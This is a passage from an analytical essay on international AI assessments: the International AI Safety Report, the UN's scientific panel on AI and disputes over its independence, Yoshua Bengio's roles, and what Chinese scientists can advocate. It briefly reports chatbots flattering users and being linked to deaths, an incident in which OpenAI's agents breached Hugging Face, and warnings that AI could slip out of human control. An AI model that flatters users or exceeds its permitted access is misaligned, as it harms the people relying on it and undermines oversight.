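The history is less conclusive than it looks. Tobacco and carbon dioxide were dangerous, so in hindsight every call for patience sounds dishonest. A fair test would include false alarms, where the people asking for more evidence were right, and the paper has none. An argument also isn't wrong just because a company benefits from it. Casper and his co-authors themselves warn against treating everyone who asks for evidence as one camp.

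Their proposal is better than the analogy. They distinguish rules about what developers may do, such as a ban on certain systems, from rules about how developers work, such as a duty to register large models, report accidents or let outsiders assess the risks. They argue that uncertainty can be a reason to postpone the first kind but is a reason to adopt the second, which produces the missing evidence. They list fifteen measures of the second kind. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine, while Britain, Canada and the United States had each adopted one, a government institute to study AI.

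Anna and Ben could agree on this. Suppose that an inquiry adds a loss of 0.1 on the table's scale and reveals in time whether the danger is real. Without it, Anna's best choice would lead to an average loss of 0.7 and Ben's to 0.3, so both should support the inquiry. But if the answer arrives after the damage, the inquiry has added 0.1 to their losses without helping them choose, which is the case that the report's writers fear. Companies would also dispute that the loss from an inquiry is so small, and they have some reason to expect that a government that learns more will regulate more. Casper and his co-authors accept that this could happen, but reply that a democracy should not need protection from its own information.

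They make these recommendations openly, so they can't be accused of hidden advocacy. Casper and Bommasani also both helped write the two editions of the report, which makes no recommendations. Of the seventeen people who signed the article Casper attacked, seven worked on the 2025 edition as writers or senior advisers. It is hard to argue that one side captured the report when people from both sides worked on it.

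### What the report has influenced

The report's easiest effect to document is its access to governments. The writers presented the interim version at the Seoul summit, and the first and second full editions appeared in time for the summits in Paris and Delhi. Ministers from Britain, France and India have contributed forewords. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) records that Singapore's minister Josephine Teo and the head of Britain's AI Security Institute joined a public discussion of the 2026 edition at the Delhi summit. No open letter has secured such regular contact with governments, though governments commissioned the report and could be expected to take part.

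Evidence that the report changed a law is much harder to find. The European Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024, two months before the interim version came out. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most advanced models, but leading developers had already promised in Seoul to set limits on risk. The Glasgow climate text includes the IPCC's figures, and the Kyoto Protocol uses its methods. Bengio's team can't yet cite a comparable passage, and its report makes no recommendations, which leaves negotiators little wording to copy.

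Researchers have used the report to support their arguments. Casper and his co-authors, for example, quote the interim version on how poorly laboratory tests predict AI's effects on society. Such use may matter more in the long run than it seems to now, since officials often learn about the science from other people's summaries.

The report now has a competitor with a wider membership. In the summer of 2026, the UN brought its 193 member states to Geneva for their first formal dialogue on governing AI. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), the scientific assessment they had to work from was the first report of the UN's own panel.

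## The UN scientific panel on AI and the dispute over its independence

The forty members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, which Bengio also co-chairs, write for all 193 UN member states, whereas about thirty governments back Bengio's report. They must also assess the benefits of AI, which his report leaves out. The panel's critics accept most of its findings and argue mainly about whether companies, governments or the UN itself could influence what its members write.

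### How the General Assembly set up the panel

In 2024 an advisory body convened by the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, recommended a scientific panel and a global dialogue on governing AI. The General Assembly created both by consensus on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325. According to the panel's *FAQ*, the members summarise existing research once a year and may issue shorter "thematic briefs" in between. As at the IPCC, their work must be relevant to policy but not prescriptive, which rules out issue advocacy. The resolution also restricts them to non-military uses of AI, so they cannot assess autonomous weapons, the subject on which AI scientists have campaigned longest for a red line.

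More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. According to the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*, three UN bodies reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Guterres then proposed forty people to the Assembly. They come from 37 countries, with two members each from the United States, China and Germany. Their three-year terms began on 12 February 2026 (Minkara, 2026). In March they elected two co-chairs, Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize.

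The Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against. China, Russia and most American allies voted in favour. The American delegate said that the panel went far beyond the UN's mandate and that governing AI was not a matter for the UN. The panel had not yet written anything, so the objection cannot have been a response to its findings or to advocacy by its members as a panel. Members sit in a personal capacity, so two American researchers, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, serve on the panel despite the US vote.

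The Assembly had asked Guterres to support the panel "within existing resources". At his February press conference, according to the United Nations transcript, a reporter pointed out that there were none, since the organisation expected to run out of money by July. Guterres answered that he was sure he would find funding for such a purpose. The money came from the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and from the Omidyar Network Fund, which draws on the fortune of eBay's founder.

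### What the members reported in July 2026

The panel met once in person, for three days, and more than sixty times online. It published its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) on 1 July, four months after it first met. The members found that AI's abilities were still improving quickly, and that the length of software tasks the best systems can complete was doubling every four to seven months. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week. But the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15 per cent.

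The members also reported that AI helps most where other services are already in place. In India, AI screened more than 600,000 people for diabetic eye disease, and it saved thousands from blindness because a network of clinics could treat them. Elsewhere, AI has done harm. Machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". The members linked several deaths to chatbots that flatter their users. They also said that nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems.

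Their mandate requires them to document disagreement as well as consensus, and they did this best in economics. Forecasts of AI's effect range from a productivity gain of less than 1 per cent over ten years to a tenfold rise in output if machines do nearly all work, and the members traced the gap to different assumptions. They also compared an American study with Danish data. The American study found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI fell by about 15 per cent relative to others, while the Danish data showed almost no effect. The members concluded that national institutions make a difference. This is plausible, but the American figure covers only young workers, so the two results may not be comparable.

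They were less careful about elections. They wrote in an early chapter that there are documented cases of elections "being heavily influenced" by deepfakes of candidates, but in a later box that some experts see AI interference in recent elections and others contest this. An official who read only the early chapter would not learn about the dispute.

The disclaimer at the front doesn't help such a reader much. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings (they presumably meant "unanimous"), but don't say who disagreed or about what. They also have no fixed vocabulary for confidence like the IPCC's. Ressa told reporters that the panel required broad scientific consensus before including a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). Applied strictly, that test would exclude the disagreements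 the panel is supposed to document, though the economics pages suggest that the members were less strict.

Most of the text describes rather than recommends, but there are lapses. The members wrote that legal incentives "are needed" for companies to build safer systems, and that the arrival of AI agents "demands action". They called the existing forums for talks between AI developers, governments and scientists "thematic, partial and ad hoc", and a UN-based platform "one promising option". They also wrote that a Global Fund on AI, which Guterres had proposed, "may help" poorer countries. An article in Tech Policy Press, *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration but UN's Vision Entrenches It*, treats the fund as the panel's own proposed response to the concentration of AI, which is a stronger claim than "may help". Still, an honest broker would have compared the fund with its alternatives,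 including the likely costs of each, and this panel, which the UN created, mentioned a UN project favourably without doing so.

### Guterres's "Do not wait"

Introducing the report to the press, Guterres said he drew one lesson from it: if common rules are slow to arrive, governments and the public will lose influence over where AI leads. He therefore urged governments, "Do not wait." He then left the co-chairs to present their findings, "in full respect for the Panel's independence" (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026)).

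The members had taken the term "evidence dilemma", meaning the choice between acting early and waiting, from Bengio's other report. Guterres argued for acting early. He holds a political office and was advocating openly, which Pielke would not object to. Leaving the room was a sensible way to mark the difference between his role and the panel's.

The panel's press release (2026) blurred that difference. Guterres presented the claim that "the cost of waiting is rising" as the report's message, although the members had not estimated that cost. Ressa said that the risks to societies, to security and "to our species" were too high. Whether a risk is too high is a value judgement, which the members had not made in the report. Amandeep Singh Gill, Guterres's envoy for digital technology, said that the findings were "independently verified", but the members said that they had yet to consult outside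 experts more widely. A journalist in a hurry would read the press release first and might not read the report.

It is hard to say how this affected the panel's perceived neutrality. The two governments that voted against the panel's members, the United States and Paraguay, had already done so in February, and the critics who wrote about the report in July had other complaints. Guterres's presence also brought the new panel attention it could hardly have attracted alone.

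### The Geneva dialogue and the first thematic brief

The panel sent the report to all 193 governments five days before the Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva on 6 July. The General Assembly had also held an informal briefing on the panel on 19 June, and more than thirty of the forty members were due to attend in Geneva. Officials, companies, academics and civil society groups were due to spend two days there discussing how to regulate AI, according to a UN News (2026) preview. The dialogue gave the members access to nearly every government at once, but it has no power to regulate or enforce anything. Ministries also had only five days before it opened to form a position on the new assessment.

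The first thematic brief followed on 21 September and covered the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which OpenAI had disclosed two months earlier. According to the panel's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the members distinguished what the incident had shown from what might happen with more capable agents. They did not predict a severe loss of control, but did not treat that uncertainty as reassurance. They also suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. Bengio used the occasion to question how developers train AI agents.

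Two months is very short compared with the IPCC's cycle of about seven years. The drawback is less review, since the members released the brief as an "advance unedited version", and thematic briefs go through less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. The panel can also claim only limited credit for the call by 22 political leaders for control of the most advanced AI models. The leaders issued it on the day the brief came out, so they must have settled most of their wording beforehand.

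### Complaints about evidence and priorities

Five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published the most detailed criticism the day after the dialogue ended. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue that the panel's members presented "a smoothed broad consensus" instead of showing where they differed. The report's passages on elections support this criticism, but its pages on economics count against it. Virginia Dignum had served on the advisory body that proposed the panel, so the group is not hostile to the idea of a panel.

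The Umeå group also objects to the panel's evidence. The panel's members warned that AI companies largely design their own safety tests and that government experts mostly see the results companies choose to share. Yet in a box on hacking, the members relied on Anthropic's own web pages for what its Mythos model had found, including a 27-year-old flaw in an operating system known for its security, though the box's figures for the Firefox browser come from Mozilla, whose engineers fixed the bugs. The Umeå group's other example, the doubling time for software tasks, is weaker because it comes from METR, a non-profit that runs its own tests. The members could have answered much of this complaint by marking company sources with an asterisk, as Bengio's other report does.

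Third, Tucker and co-authors complain that the panel gave most prominence to catastrophic risks from the newest systems and covered the harms and inequalities that AI already causes in less depth.

This complaint is doubtful judging by the space the report gives each subject. Of the seven chapters on particular domains, only one deals mainly with security and control, while the others cover subjects such as health, jobs, human rights, children and neglected languages. The complaint fits the publicity better, because the panel's "central warning" on its *Preliminary Report* web page is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. Tucker and colleagues are right that the members never explained how they ranked their subjects.

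In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) sees a political choice in the panel's definition of AI and compares it with earlier definitions. In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, defined AI systems as pursuing "human-defined objectives", but it dropped "human-defined" in 2023. The EU's AI Act also omits "human-defined" but describes AI as "designed to operate" with varying autonomy. The panel used neither phrase and wrote of systems that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio argues that governments starting from such a definition will overlook the people who build the systems and should answer for them.

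Some of the panel's sentences support his criticism. The members wrote, for example, that "AI chatbots have developed sycophancy", which leaves out the people who trained them. But they also wrote that the main causes of harm are decisions about design and deployment, a passage Salvaggio quotes with approval, and that many of these decisions are made inside private firms. He is less convincing when he attributes the definition partly to Bengio's concern with existential risk, because the OECD had removed the mention of humans from its own definition before the panel existed. His worry about the future is reasonable, since the EU took much of its definition's wording from the OECD and a legislature could well copy the panel's.

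### Company ties, donors and disclosure

Four of the panel's forty members work mainly for big American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (June 2026). Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) names two of them, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft. Excluding such people would deprive the panel of members who know the industry from the inside. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (May 2025) had proposed a compromise: a separate advisory council for companies, and at most three experts with industry ties in each working group.

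To address concerns about its independence, the panel requires members to disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. As UN "experts on mission", they also promise not to take instructions from any government or other source. That promise doesn't remove conflicts of interest, since a researcher whose employer never tells her what to write still depends on it for her salary and may own its shares. Disclosure would deal with this better, but the panel had published no individual declarations when the report came out. The Umeå group compares the practice of three other bodies.

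| Body | What happens to experts' declarations of interest |
|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | Anyone can search them in a public database |
| World Health Organization | It discloses members' interests before meetings and reports |
| IPCC | Experts declare in confidence, and a standing committee reviews the forms |
| UN panel on AI, July 2026 | Members must disclose, but the public cannot see what they declared |

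On this evidence the panel is closest to the IPCC, but without a known committee to review the forms. The IPCC worked for more than twenty years without rules on conflicts of interest, and adopted them only after the scandals of 2009 and 2010 damaged its reputation. Tucker and colleagues want the panel to publish full declarations and set up a committee that can exclude a member from work on a particular subject. The panel has named its donors, but they also want to know how much each donor gave and on what conditions, which it has not published. They stress that none of this is evidence that anyone has captured the panel.

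On 25 September, Ahmed (2026) made a more serious accusation in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, alleging that the panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic. No independent confirmation is known, and the "conflicts" in the headline could mean anything from a routine declaration to a serious breach, so the article is not a safe basis for judging the panel. Public declarations of interests would let anyone check such claims. The panel's *Panel Members* page, for instance, lists Bengio as co-president of LawZero, a non-profit, but does not say who funds it.

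Even a proven tie would not show which way it had biased the text. An investor in OpenAI might want its systems to look safe, and the September brief did not help with that. Salvaggio would reply that warnings about AI's terrifying power are free advertising for the companies that sell it. Both effects are possible, which is a reason to ask members to disclose their ties instead of trying to infer their motives from their conclusions.

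Newspaper readers could also mistake a separate UN commission for the panel, as easily as they once mistook Cyrus Eaton's summer retreats for the Pugwash conferences. On the day the report came out, Axios revealed that the UN and the ITU were setting up the AI for Good Global Commission, according to Common Dreams. Its co-chairs are Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, and Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, and its members include the head of Amazon and a co-founder of Anthropic.

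### Independence from governments and from the UN

Tucker and colleagues also ask whether governments can filter what the panel writes. The panel had already posted a good answer before they wrote, stating that its findings "are not subject to UN review or approval". The members also state in the report that they had full discretion over its content. Governments therefore have no equivalent of the IPCC's line-by-line approval. Guterres told the members at their first meeting that they would set their own priorities and working methods, according to the United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*. But the members have also said they are ready to take on new tasks from governments, and have not explained whether they could refuse one.

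Tony Oweke, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations analysis, had negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. He argues that a body like this needs both scientific credibility and political legitimacy, and that more of one can mean less of the other, because governments may ignore a result they had no part in, but nobody trusts the science if they interfere. In the negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to have a modest role in guiding the panel and more say in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The two sides couldn't agree on detailed principles, so they adopted what Oweke calls a vague resolution, with no process for settling the panel's rules of procedure.

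Governments also wanted to protect the panel from the UN's own agencies, which compete for mandates and shrinking funds. Oweke says they were unwilling to give the secretariat to the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Yet Gill, who heads that office, coordinates the secretariat, and his staff handle the panel's fundraising and publicity. The three people who help with drafting come from the United Nations University and answer to the panel on content. This gives the text some protection, but not the press release in which Gill vouched for the findings. The office's role also makes the members' praise for UN projects look suspect, perhaps unfairly, since nothing suggests that anyone asked for it.

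At the IPCC, a plenary of governments sets the rules on conflicts of interest, and the same governments cut figures they dislike from the summaries. The UN panel has no such plenary, so governments can't cut its findings this way, but no outside body makes its members disclose more. The General Assembly could impose disclosure rules without editing the panel's reports. But reopening the resolution would give governments that want more control over the panel a chance to ask for it. The members can avoid that risk by publishing their declarations themselves before their next annual report, which is due for the second dialogue in New York in May 2027.

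## Yoshua Bengio as chair of assessments and signatory of appeals

Yoshua Bengio is probably the member of the forty-person UN panel whose declaration of interests outsiders would most like to read. He has led both international assessments of AI, neither of which is allowed to recommend a policy. Over the same years he has signed appeals for a pause and for a ban on superintelligence, supported legislation and founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to design safer AI. The best-known climate scientists usually chose either assessment or advocacy. James Hansen campaigned but never led an IPCC report, while Susan Solomon co-chaired one and kept out of policy.

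### Assessment and advocacy since 2023

Bengio had already signed two appeals when Britain, as host of the Bletchley summit, chose him to chair what became the International AI Safety Report. Mila announced the appointment in *Yoshua Bengio commissioned by the UK*.

| Date | Work on assessments | Appeals, legislation and LawZero |
|---|---|---|
| March–May 2023 | | Signs the pause letter and the extinction statement |
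| July 2023 | | Tells a US Senate subcommittee that AI needs regulation |
| November 2023 | Britain commissions him to chair the report | |
| May 2024 | Interim report goes to the Seoul summit | |
| August 2024 | | Supports SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill |
| January 2025 | First full edition | |
| June 2025 | | Launches LawZero |
| September–October 2025 | Update on AI capabilities | Signs the Red Lines call and the superintelligence statement |
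| February–March 2026 | Second full edition; joins the UN panel and becomes co-chair | |
| July 2026 | Presents the panel's first report | |
| 16 September 2026 | | Canada and Germany award LawZero CAN$300 million |
| 21 September 2026 | Speaks at a panel event in New York | |
| 23 September 2026 | | Asks the UN Security Council for licensing and international agreements |
| 28 September 2026 | | Publishes the intelligence explosion paper with more than twenty others |

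The California bill would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and to be able to shut the models down. Bengio backed it in a joint letter with Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig while his team was preparing the first full edition of the assessment. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the following month.

Bengio also sits on the scientific panel for the EU's AI Act, chairs a group that advises Canada's AI Safety Institute, and serves on the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a British research fund, according to Kahl's *One Expert, Many Seats* (2026). Kahl found that Bengio's last documented term as chair of the International AI Safety Report ended on 31 March 2026, with no sign of a renewal.

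### How he says he keeps them apart

In July 2024 TIME asked Bengio about moving from "pure science" to policy advocacy. He said he was still doing science, now on safety, but was also spending a lot of time on regulation, the media, international organisations and talks with governments. He did not distinguish between chairing an assessment and arguing for a policy. That year he also announced the interim report on his website, in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. He noted that the report made no policy recommendations, "as requested", but one of the takeaways he listed was a mild appeal, presented as a finding, that "we should take advantage of our collective agency" as soon as possible.

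By 2026, Bengio was making it clear more often when he was speaking as a researcher and not as the report's chair. He did so when he told Transformer that an international agreement was in countries' rational interest. Rajendra Pachauri had made the same distinction at the IPCC, but the InterAcademy Council doubted that it worked.

Bengio gave his fullest explanation on 1 July 2026, when he and Maria Ressa presented the UN panel's report to the press. An AFP reporter pointed out that many IPCC experts had ended up campaigning on climate change, and asked whether the new panel should be able to make recommendations. According to the UN's automatic, unofficial transcript, Bengio replied that he and Ressa were both active in policy discussions outside the UN because scientists' voices matter. Inside the panel, he said, they separated truth from preferences, since "when they mix, the truth gets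 distorted". He cited the wrangling over the IPCC's summaries, and said that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and "pollute" its ability to provide evidence.

This is close to Pielke's view that a scientist takes on a role for a particular occasion. But the roles were hard to keep apart even within one press conference. A Reuters reporter suggested that poorer countries would need a broader initiative, because none could close the gap in AI alone. "I didn't say it, but yeah," Bengio answered. Asked about urgency, he said his role was to warn that AI might soon accelerate its own development and that "we're not ready". In Roussos's terms, he was advocating attention to a problem, not a policy. Ressa went further, saying that if governments failed to act, the matter had to go to the people, but she first specified that she was speaking "not as a panel chair".

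### The week of 21 September 2026

The panel held a public event in New York on 21 September, during the General Assembly's annual meeting. Earlier that month, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, had claimed that the people building AI thought it "could kill us all" before the end of the decade. AFP asked the panel's members about such statements, and The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* reported their answers.

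Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind said that scientists should work out what they know and what they don't, and that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Ressa complained that people had long treated AI as either the end of everything or nothing to worry about, when the truth was "far more nuanced". Bengio distinguished what scientists know about the risks from what can only be "plausibly extrapolated" from the evidence, where experts still disagree. He objected to shouting about the risks, because "someone else can also shout very loudly". He wanted a rational global discussion of both the uncertainty and the severity of the risks.

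All three had reasons other than the evidence to speak this way. Barral's employer would gain from a calmer debate, and the co-chairs need governments that disagree about AI to trust the same panel. Ressa herself had said in July that the risks "to our species" were too high.

Bengio's other statements that month were more forceful. On 15 September he told AFP that people like him had long expected AI to slip out of control. He said "one extreme could be the destruction of humanity", but stressed that this was an extreme (The Straits Times, *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*). On 23 September he addressed the Security Council. In his published text, *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he called the dangers "real and imminent" and accused a handful of companies and countries of taking "reckless risks". He asked for licences for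 the most advanced AI, compulsory liability insurance, proof of safety before training and international agreements.

The speech does not contradict what he had said two days earlier, since he told the Council that the future was "uncertain and debated" and based his alarm on real incidents. But he also proposed policies, the licences and the insurance, at the UN, and his text never mentions the UN panel he co-chairs. A diplomat who attended both events would have needed to know the panel's rules to tell which statements the other 39 members supported.

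### Do the roles conflict?

A government that dislikes licensing can dismiss an assessment more easily if its chair has campaigned for licensing. In several of the experiments on advocacy, scientists lost the most trust among people who already disagreed with them, and those are the people an assessment is supposed to reach.

The chair can also influence a text without writing a biased sentence. Kahl notes that Bengio had authority over the scope of the International AI Safety Report and the choice of its writers and senior advisers. The second edition shifted from subjects such as bias and privacy towards loss of control, one of the three threats he described to the Security Council. This shift may have had nothing to do with Bengio's views, but a reader who knew those views but not the writers' explanation would suspect that he had influenced it.

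LawZero adds a financial interest, because it gains if governments believe that current AI is unsafe and that a safer design is possible. Bengio asked the Security Council for joint work on AI that is "safe by design". The British fund on whose advisory board he sits has awarded LawZero up to £697,756 over 21 months. According to Kahl, a minister told the House of Lords that the board has no part in choosing grants, but did not answer a question about what interests its members had declared. Germany, which is funding LawZero jointly with Canada, also helps to fund the UN panel. None of this shows that money affected a finding, and the British grant goes to LawZero, not to Bengio personally. But the panel Bengio co-chairs has to judge how well methods of controlling AI work, and he runs an institute that is developing one.

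However, Bengio writes neither assessment alone. The International AI Safety Report has outside reviewers and about 100 contributors, including prominent sceptics of extinction forecasts. Ressa argued in July that forty scientists who have to agree do not "drift toward the most alarming claim", because the most disputed findings need the most evidence and negotiation. She called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She was defending her own panel, but the texts support her. Neither assessment proposes the licences or compulsory insurance that Bengio wants, and events have made parts of the 2026 International AI Safety Report look too reassuring.

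His opinions are also public, so this is not stealth advocacy. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the Office of the Chair's press release for the second edition, lists his LawZero post next to his title as chair. Readers can allow for opinions he has stated so often, which would be harder if he had kept them to himself.

### What critics and governments have done

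Some critics have used Bengio's advocacy against the assessments. Salvaggio aimed his complaint about the UN panel's definition of AI partly at Bengio's "x-risk orientation", or concern with existential risk. Tucker and colleagues observe that the panel's emphasis on catastrophic risk mirrors the research agendas of some of its most prominent members. They argue that without an explanation of the panel's priorities, readers cannot tell whether these reflect the evidence or the panel's membership. They do not name Bengio, and they say they don't doubt anyone's integrity. Kahl likewise says that his questions are for institutions and are not allegations against the scientist.

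No government is known to have rejected either assessment because of Bengio's campaigning. The United States never explained why it declined to back the 2026 International AI Safety Report. Bengio told TIME that the refusal was "largely symbolic" but that "the greater the consensus around the world, the better", according to *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026). The United States had also voted against the UN panel's membership before the members elected him co-chair.

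Governments have kept appointing him despite his advocacy. Britain chose him as chair after he signed the pause letter and kept him for a second edition after he backed the Californian bill. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved a list of panel members that included him, four months after he called for a ban on superintelligence.

The appointments are weaker evidence that people see Bengio as neutral. Kahl points out that Britain's 2023 announcement listed Bengio's seat on a UN advisory board among his credentials, so later appointments may partly repeat earlier ones. Recognition tends to attract more recognition, which the sociologist Robert Merton called the Matthew effect. Governments that appoint Bengio may also already share his concerns. A government that opposed his proposals but still relied on his assessments would be better evidence, but no clear case is known.

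### Geoffrey Hinton's choice

Hinton did not sign the pause letter in March 2023, when he still worked for Google. He told *The New York Times* that he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had resigned. He left that spring, aged 75, saying he had done so that he could discuss the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google. Within weeks he had signed the extinction statement.

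Geoffrey Hinton has signed many of the same appeals as Bengio, and has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. The International AI Safety Report gives no such figure, and if its chair announced one, readers would probably take it for a finding. Hinton was one of many senior advisers to the 2025 edition but has never chaired an assessment, so he speaks only for himself.

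Hinton's freedom to campaign without an official post has not brought him more influence over policy than Bengio has. Both men signed the sentence that Rishi Sunak quoted, and both backed the bill that Newsom vetoed. Bengio has also led the writing of reports that governments receive before their summits. But Hinton is a Nobel laureate whom politicians would listen to in any case, so his example is weak evidence of what a less famous scientist would lose by campaigning without such a post.

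### Safeguards and their costs

Publishing declarations of interests would be the easiest safeguard. According to Kahl, the UN assessed candidates' declarations before nominating them and agreed on measures such as recusal where necessary, so much of the work is already done. Experts would lose some privacy, a few might refuse to serve, and opponents would search the declarations for material to use against them. Disclosure would do little about Bengio's opinions, which are already public, but it could show who funds LawZero and what he has agreed to stay out of. Kahl also wants each institution to consider an expert's other posts when they affect the role it is offering, since a procurement office checks only its contract and a grant panel only its applications.

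Recusal works better for financial interests than for opinions. Bengio could step out when colleagues assess the methods of LawZero or its direct competitors, and the panel would lose little. But if he had to withdraw from everything on loss of control, the panel would lose one of its leading experts on a central subject, and there would be little point in having him as co-chair.

A co-chair with different opinions could question the choice of topics before a draft exists. Ressa partly does this, because her main subject is disinformation, but she is also a campaigner. A researcher who doubts that catastrophe is likely would be a stronger counterweight. Chairs with opposing views would take longer to agree and might settle on vague wording, which would worsen the "smoothed" consensus that Tucker and colleagues already criticise. The appointing body would also have to decide which disagreement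 the chairs should represent, and someone worried about jobs or surveillance might feel as excluded as before.

The strictest rule would require a chair to abstain from appeals while in office. Had it applied from November 2023, Bengio could not have backed the Californian bill, signed the two appeals of 2025 or made his proposals to the Security Council. The appeals would have lost one of their best-known signatories, and scientists who feel a duty to warn might refuse to chair assessments. The rule also would not have undone what he signed before his appointment. A narrower version would let a chair warn of a danger but not endorse a particular law or treaty. Under that version, Bengio could have signed the extinction statement while in office, but not the call for a ban on superintelligence.

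## What Chinese AI scientists can advocate, at home and abroad

Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council that companies and countries were taking reckless risks, and no government is known to have punished him for it. A scientist in China could not safely campaign like that against Beijing's own policy. But several of China's best-known computer scientists have warned for years, both at home and abroad, that AI could escape human control or wipe out humanity, and they have kept their official posts. They have also agreed on red lines with Western colleagues, and some now represent China in international talks on AI safety.

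### How advice reaches Chinese leaders

Academics often bring policy ideas to China's leaders and advise senior Party figures, according to Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. Their study for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, is based on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents. They add that university presidents are generally Communist Party officials, who keep research in line with national goals.

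Some experts sit on advisory committees. Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua University, chaired a Ministry of Science and Technology committee that published ethical norms in 2021 telling developers to keep AI under human control at all times. Others write *neican*, internal reports that circulate among officials but not the public. If a leader writes an approving comment on such a report, ministries pay attention to it.

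Experts also work in state-linked institutes and industry bodies. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), under the industry ministry, tests AI models. Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments published by an industry alliance that the same ministry guides. The commitments adapted promises that developers had made at the Seoul summit. According to Gao's *China Cyberspace Security Association establishes a special AI regulation committee*, the 58 founding members of the association's committee on AI security included universities, the national internet emergency centre and companies such as Huawei. National standards committees write technical guidance that companies are expected to follow.

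An expert can be an issue advocate in such a committee without anyone outside knowing. This makes influence hard to document, as it was at Pugwash. An internal report would leave no public trace, whether it changed a leader's mind or he ignored it.

### Warnings are possible, campaigns are not

The Chinese Communist Party does not tolerate organised public pressure on its decisions. In 2009 a Beijing court sentenced the writer Liu Xiaobo to eleven years in prison, largely for helping to write a petition for democratic reform. A computer scientist who wanted a pause in AI training would probably not face anything so severe, but an open letter, like a petition, collects signatures against a policy. No Chinese scientist is known to have organised one against the government's AI plans. This doesn't show how many would like to, since some may support the plans and others may think they can achieve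 more through committees.

Warning about AI is much safer, because the Party also worries about losing control, though often of society rather than machines. In September 2026 China's intelligence chief, Chen Yixin, cautioned that AI could threaten the Party's hold on power, according to The News International's *China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact* (2026). Two months later Fu Xiaoqiang, who heads a research institute linked to the intelligence services, wrote on the front page of the Central Party School's newspaper that technology was advancing faster than institutions. Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026) reports that his remedies included stronger central leadership by the Party, faster legislation and a national network that would use AI to detect threats.

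State media also repeat American warnings. *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) translates a *Global Times* article about Anthropic researchers who feared that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Editors may have run the article because they shared the fear, or because it made American companies look reckless.

Chinese commentators have been much less willing to accept a slowdown. In November 2026 Global Times' *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China's AI* contrasted China's steady progress with an American debate over whether to "arbitrarily slow AI development". TASS, citing the *South China Morning Post*, reported that Gao Wen, a member of the national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that development came first. But Gao made an exception for systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals.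 Scientists who want red lines are worried about much the same systems, so they can cite this exception from a firm opponent of slowing down.

Experts can sometimes question the government's enthusiasm for AI too. Zhou Tianyong, a former deputy director of the Central Party School's research office, warned in *High Tech Is No Substitute for Economic Reform* against relying on AI to revive growth, because AI might destroy more income than it created. He accepted the leadership's aim of growth but disputed the means. An AI scientist could similarly defend a safety rule as a condition of stable development, though one economist's article does not show how far a computer scientist could go.

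### Five dialogues and a list of red lines

In October 2023 Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a form of track II diplomacy. Yao, of Tsinghua, is China's only Turing Award winner, and Zhang, his colleague there, is a former president of the internet company Baidu. The IDAIS scientists publish a joint statement after each meeting, whereas the early Pugwash leaders came to prefer private meetings without declarations.

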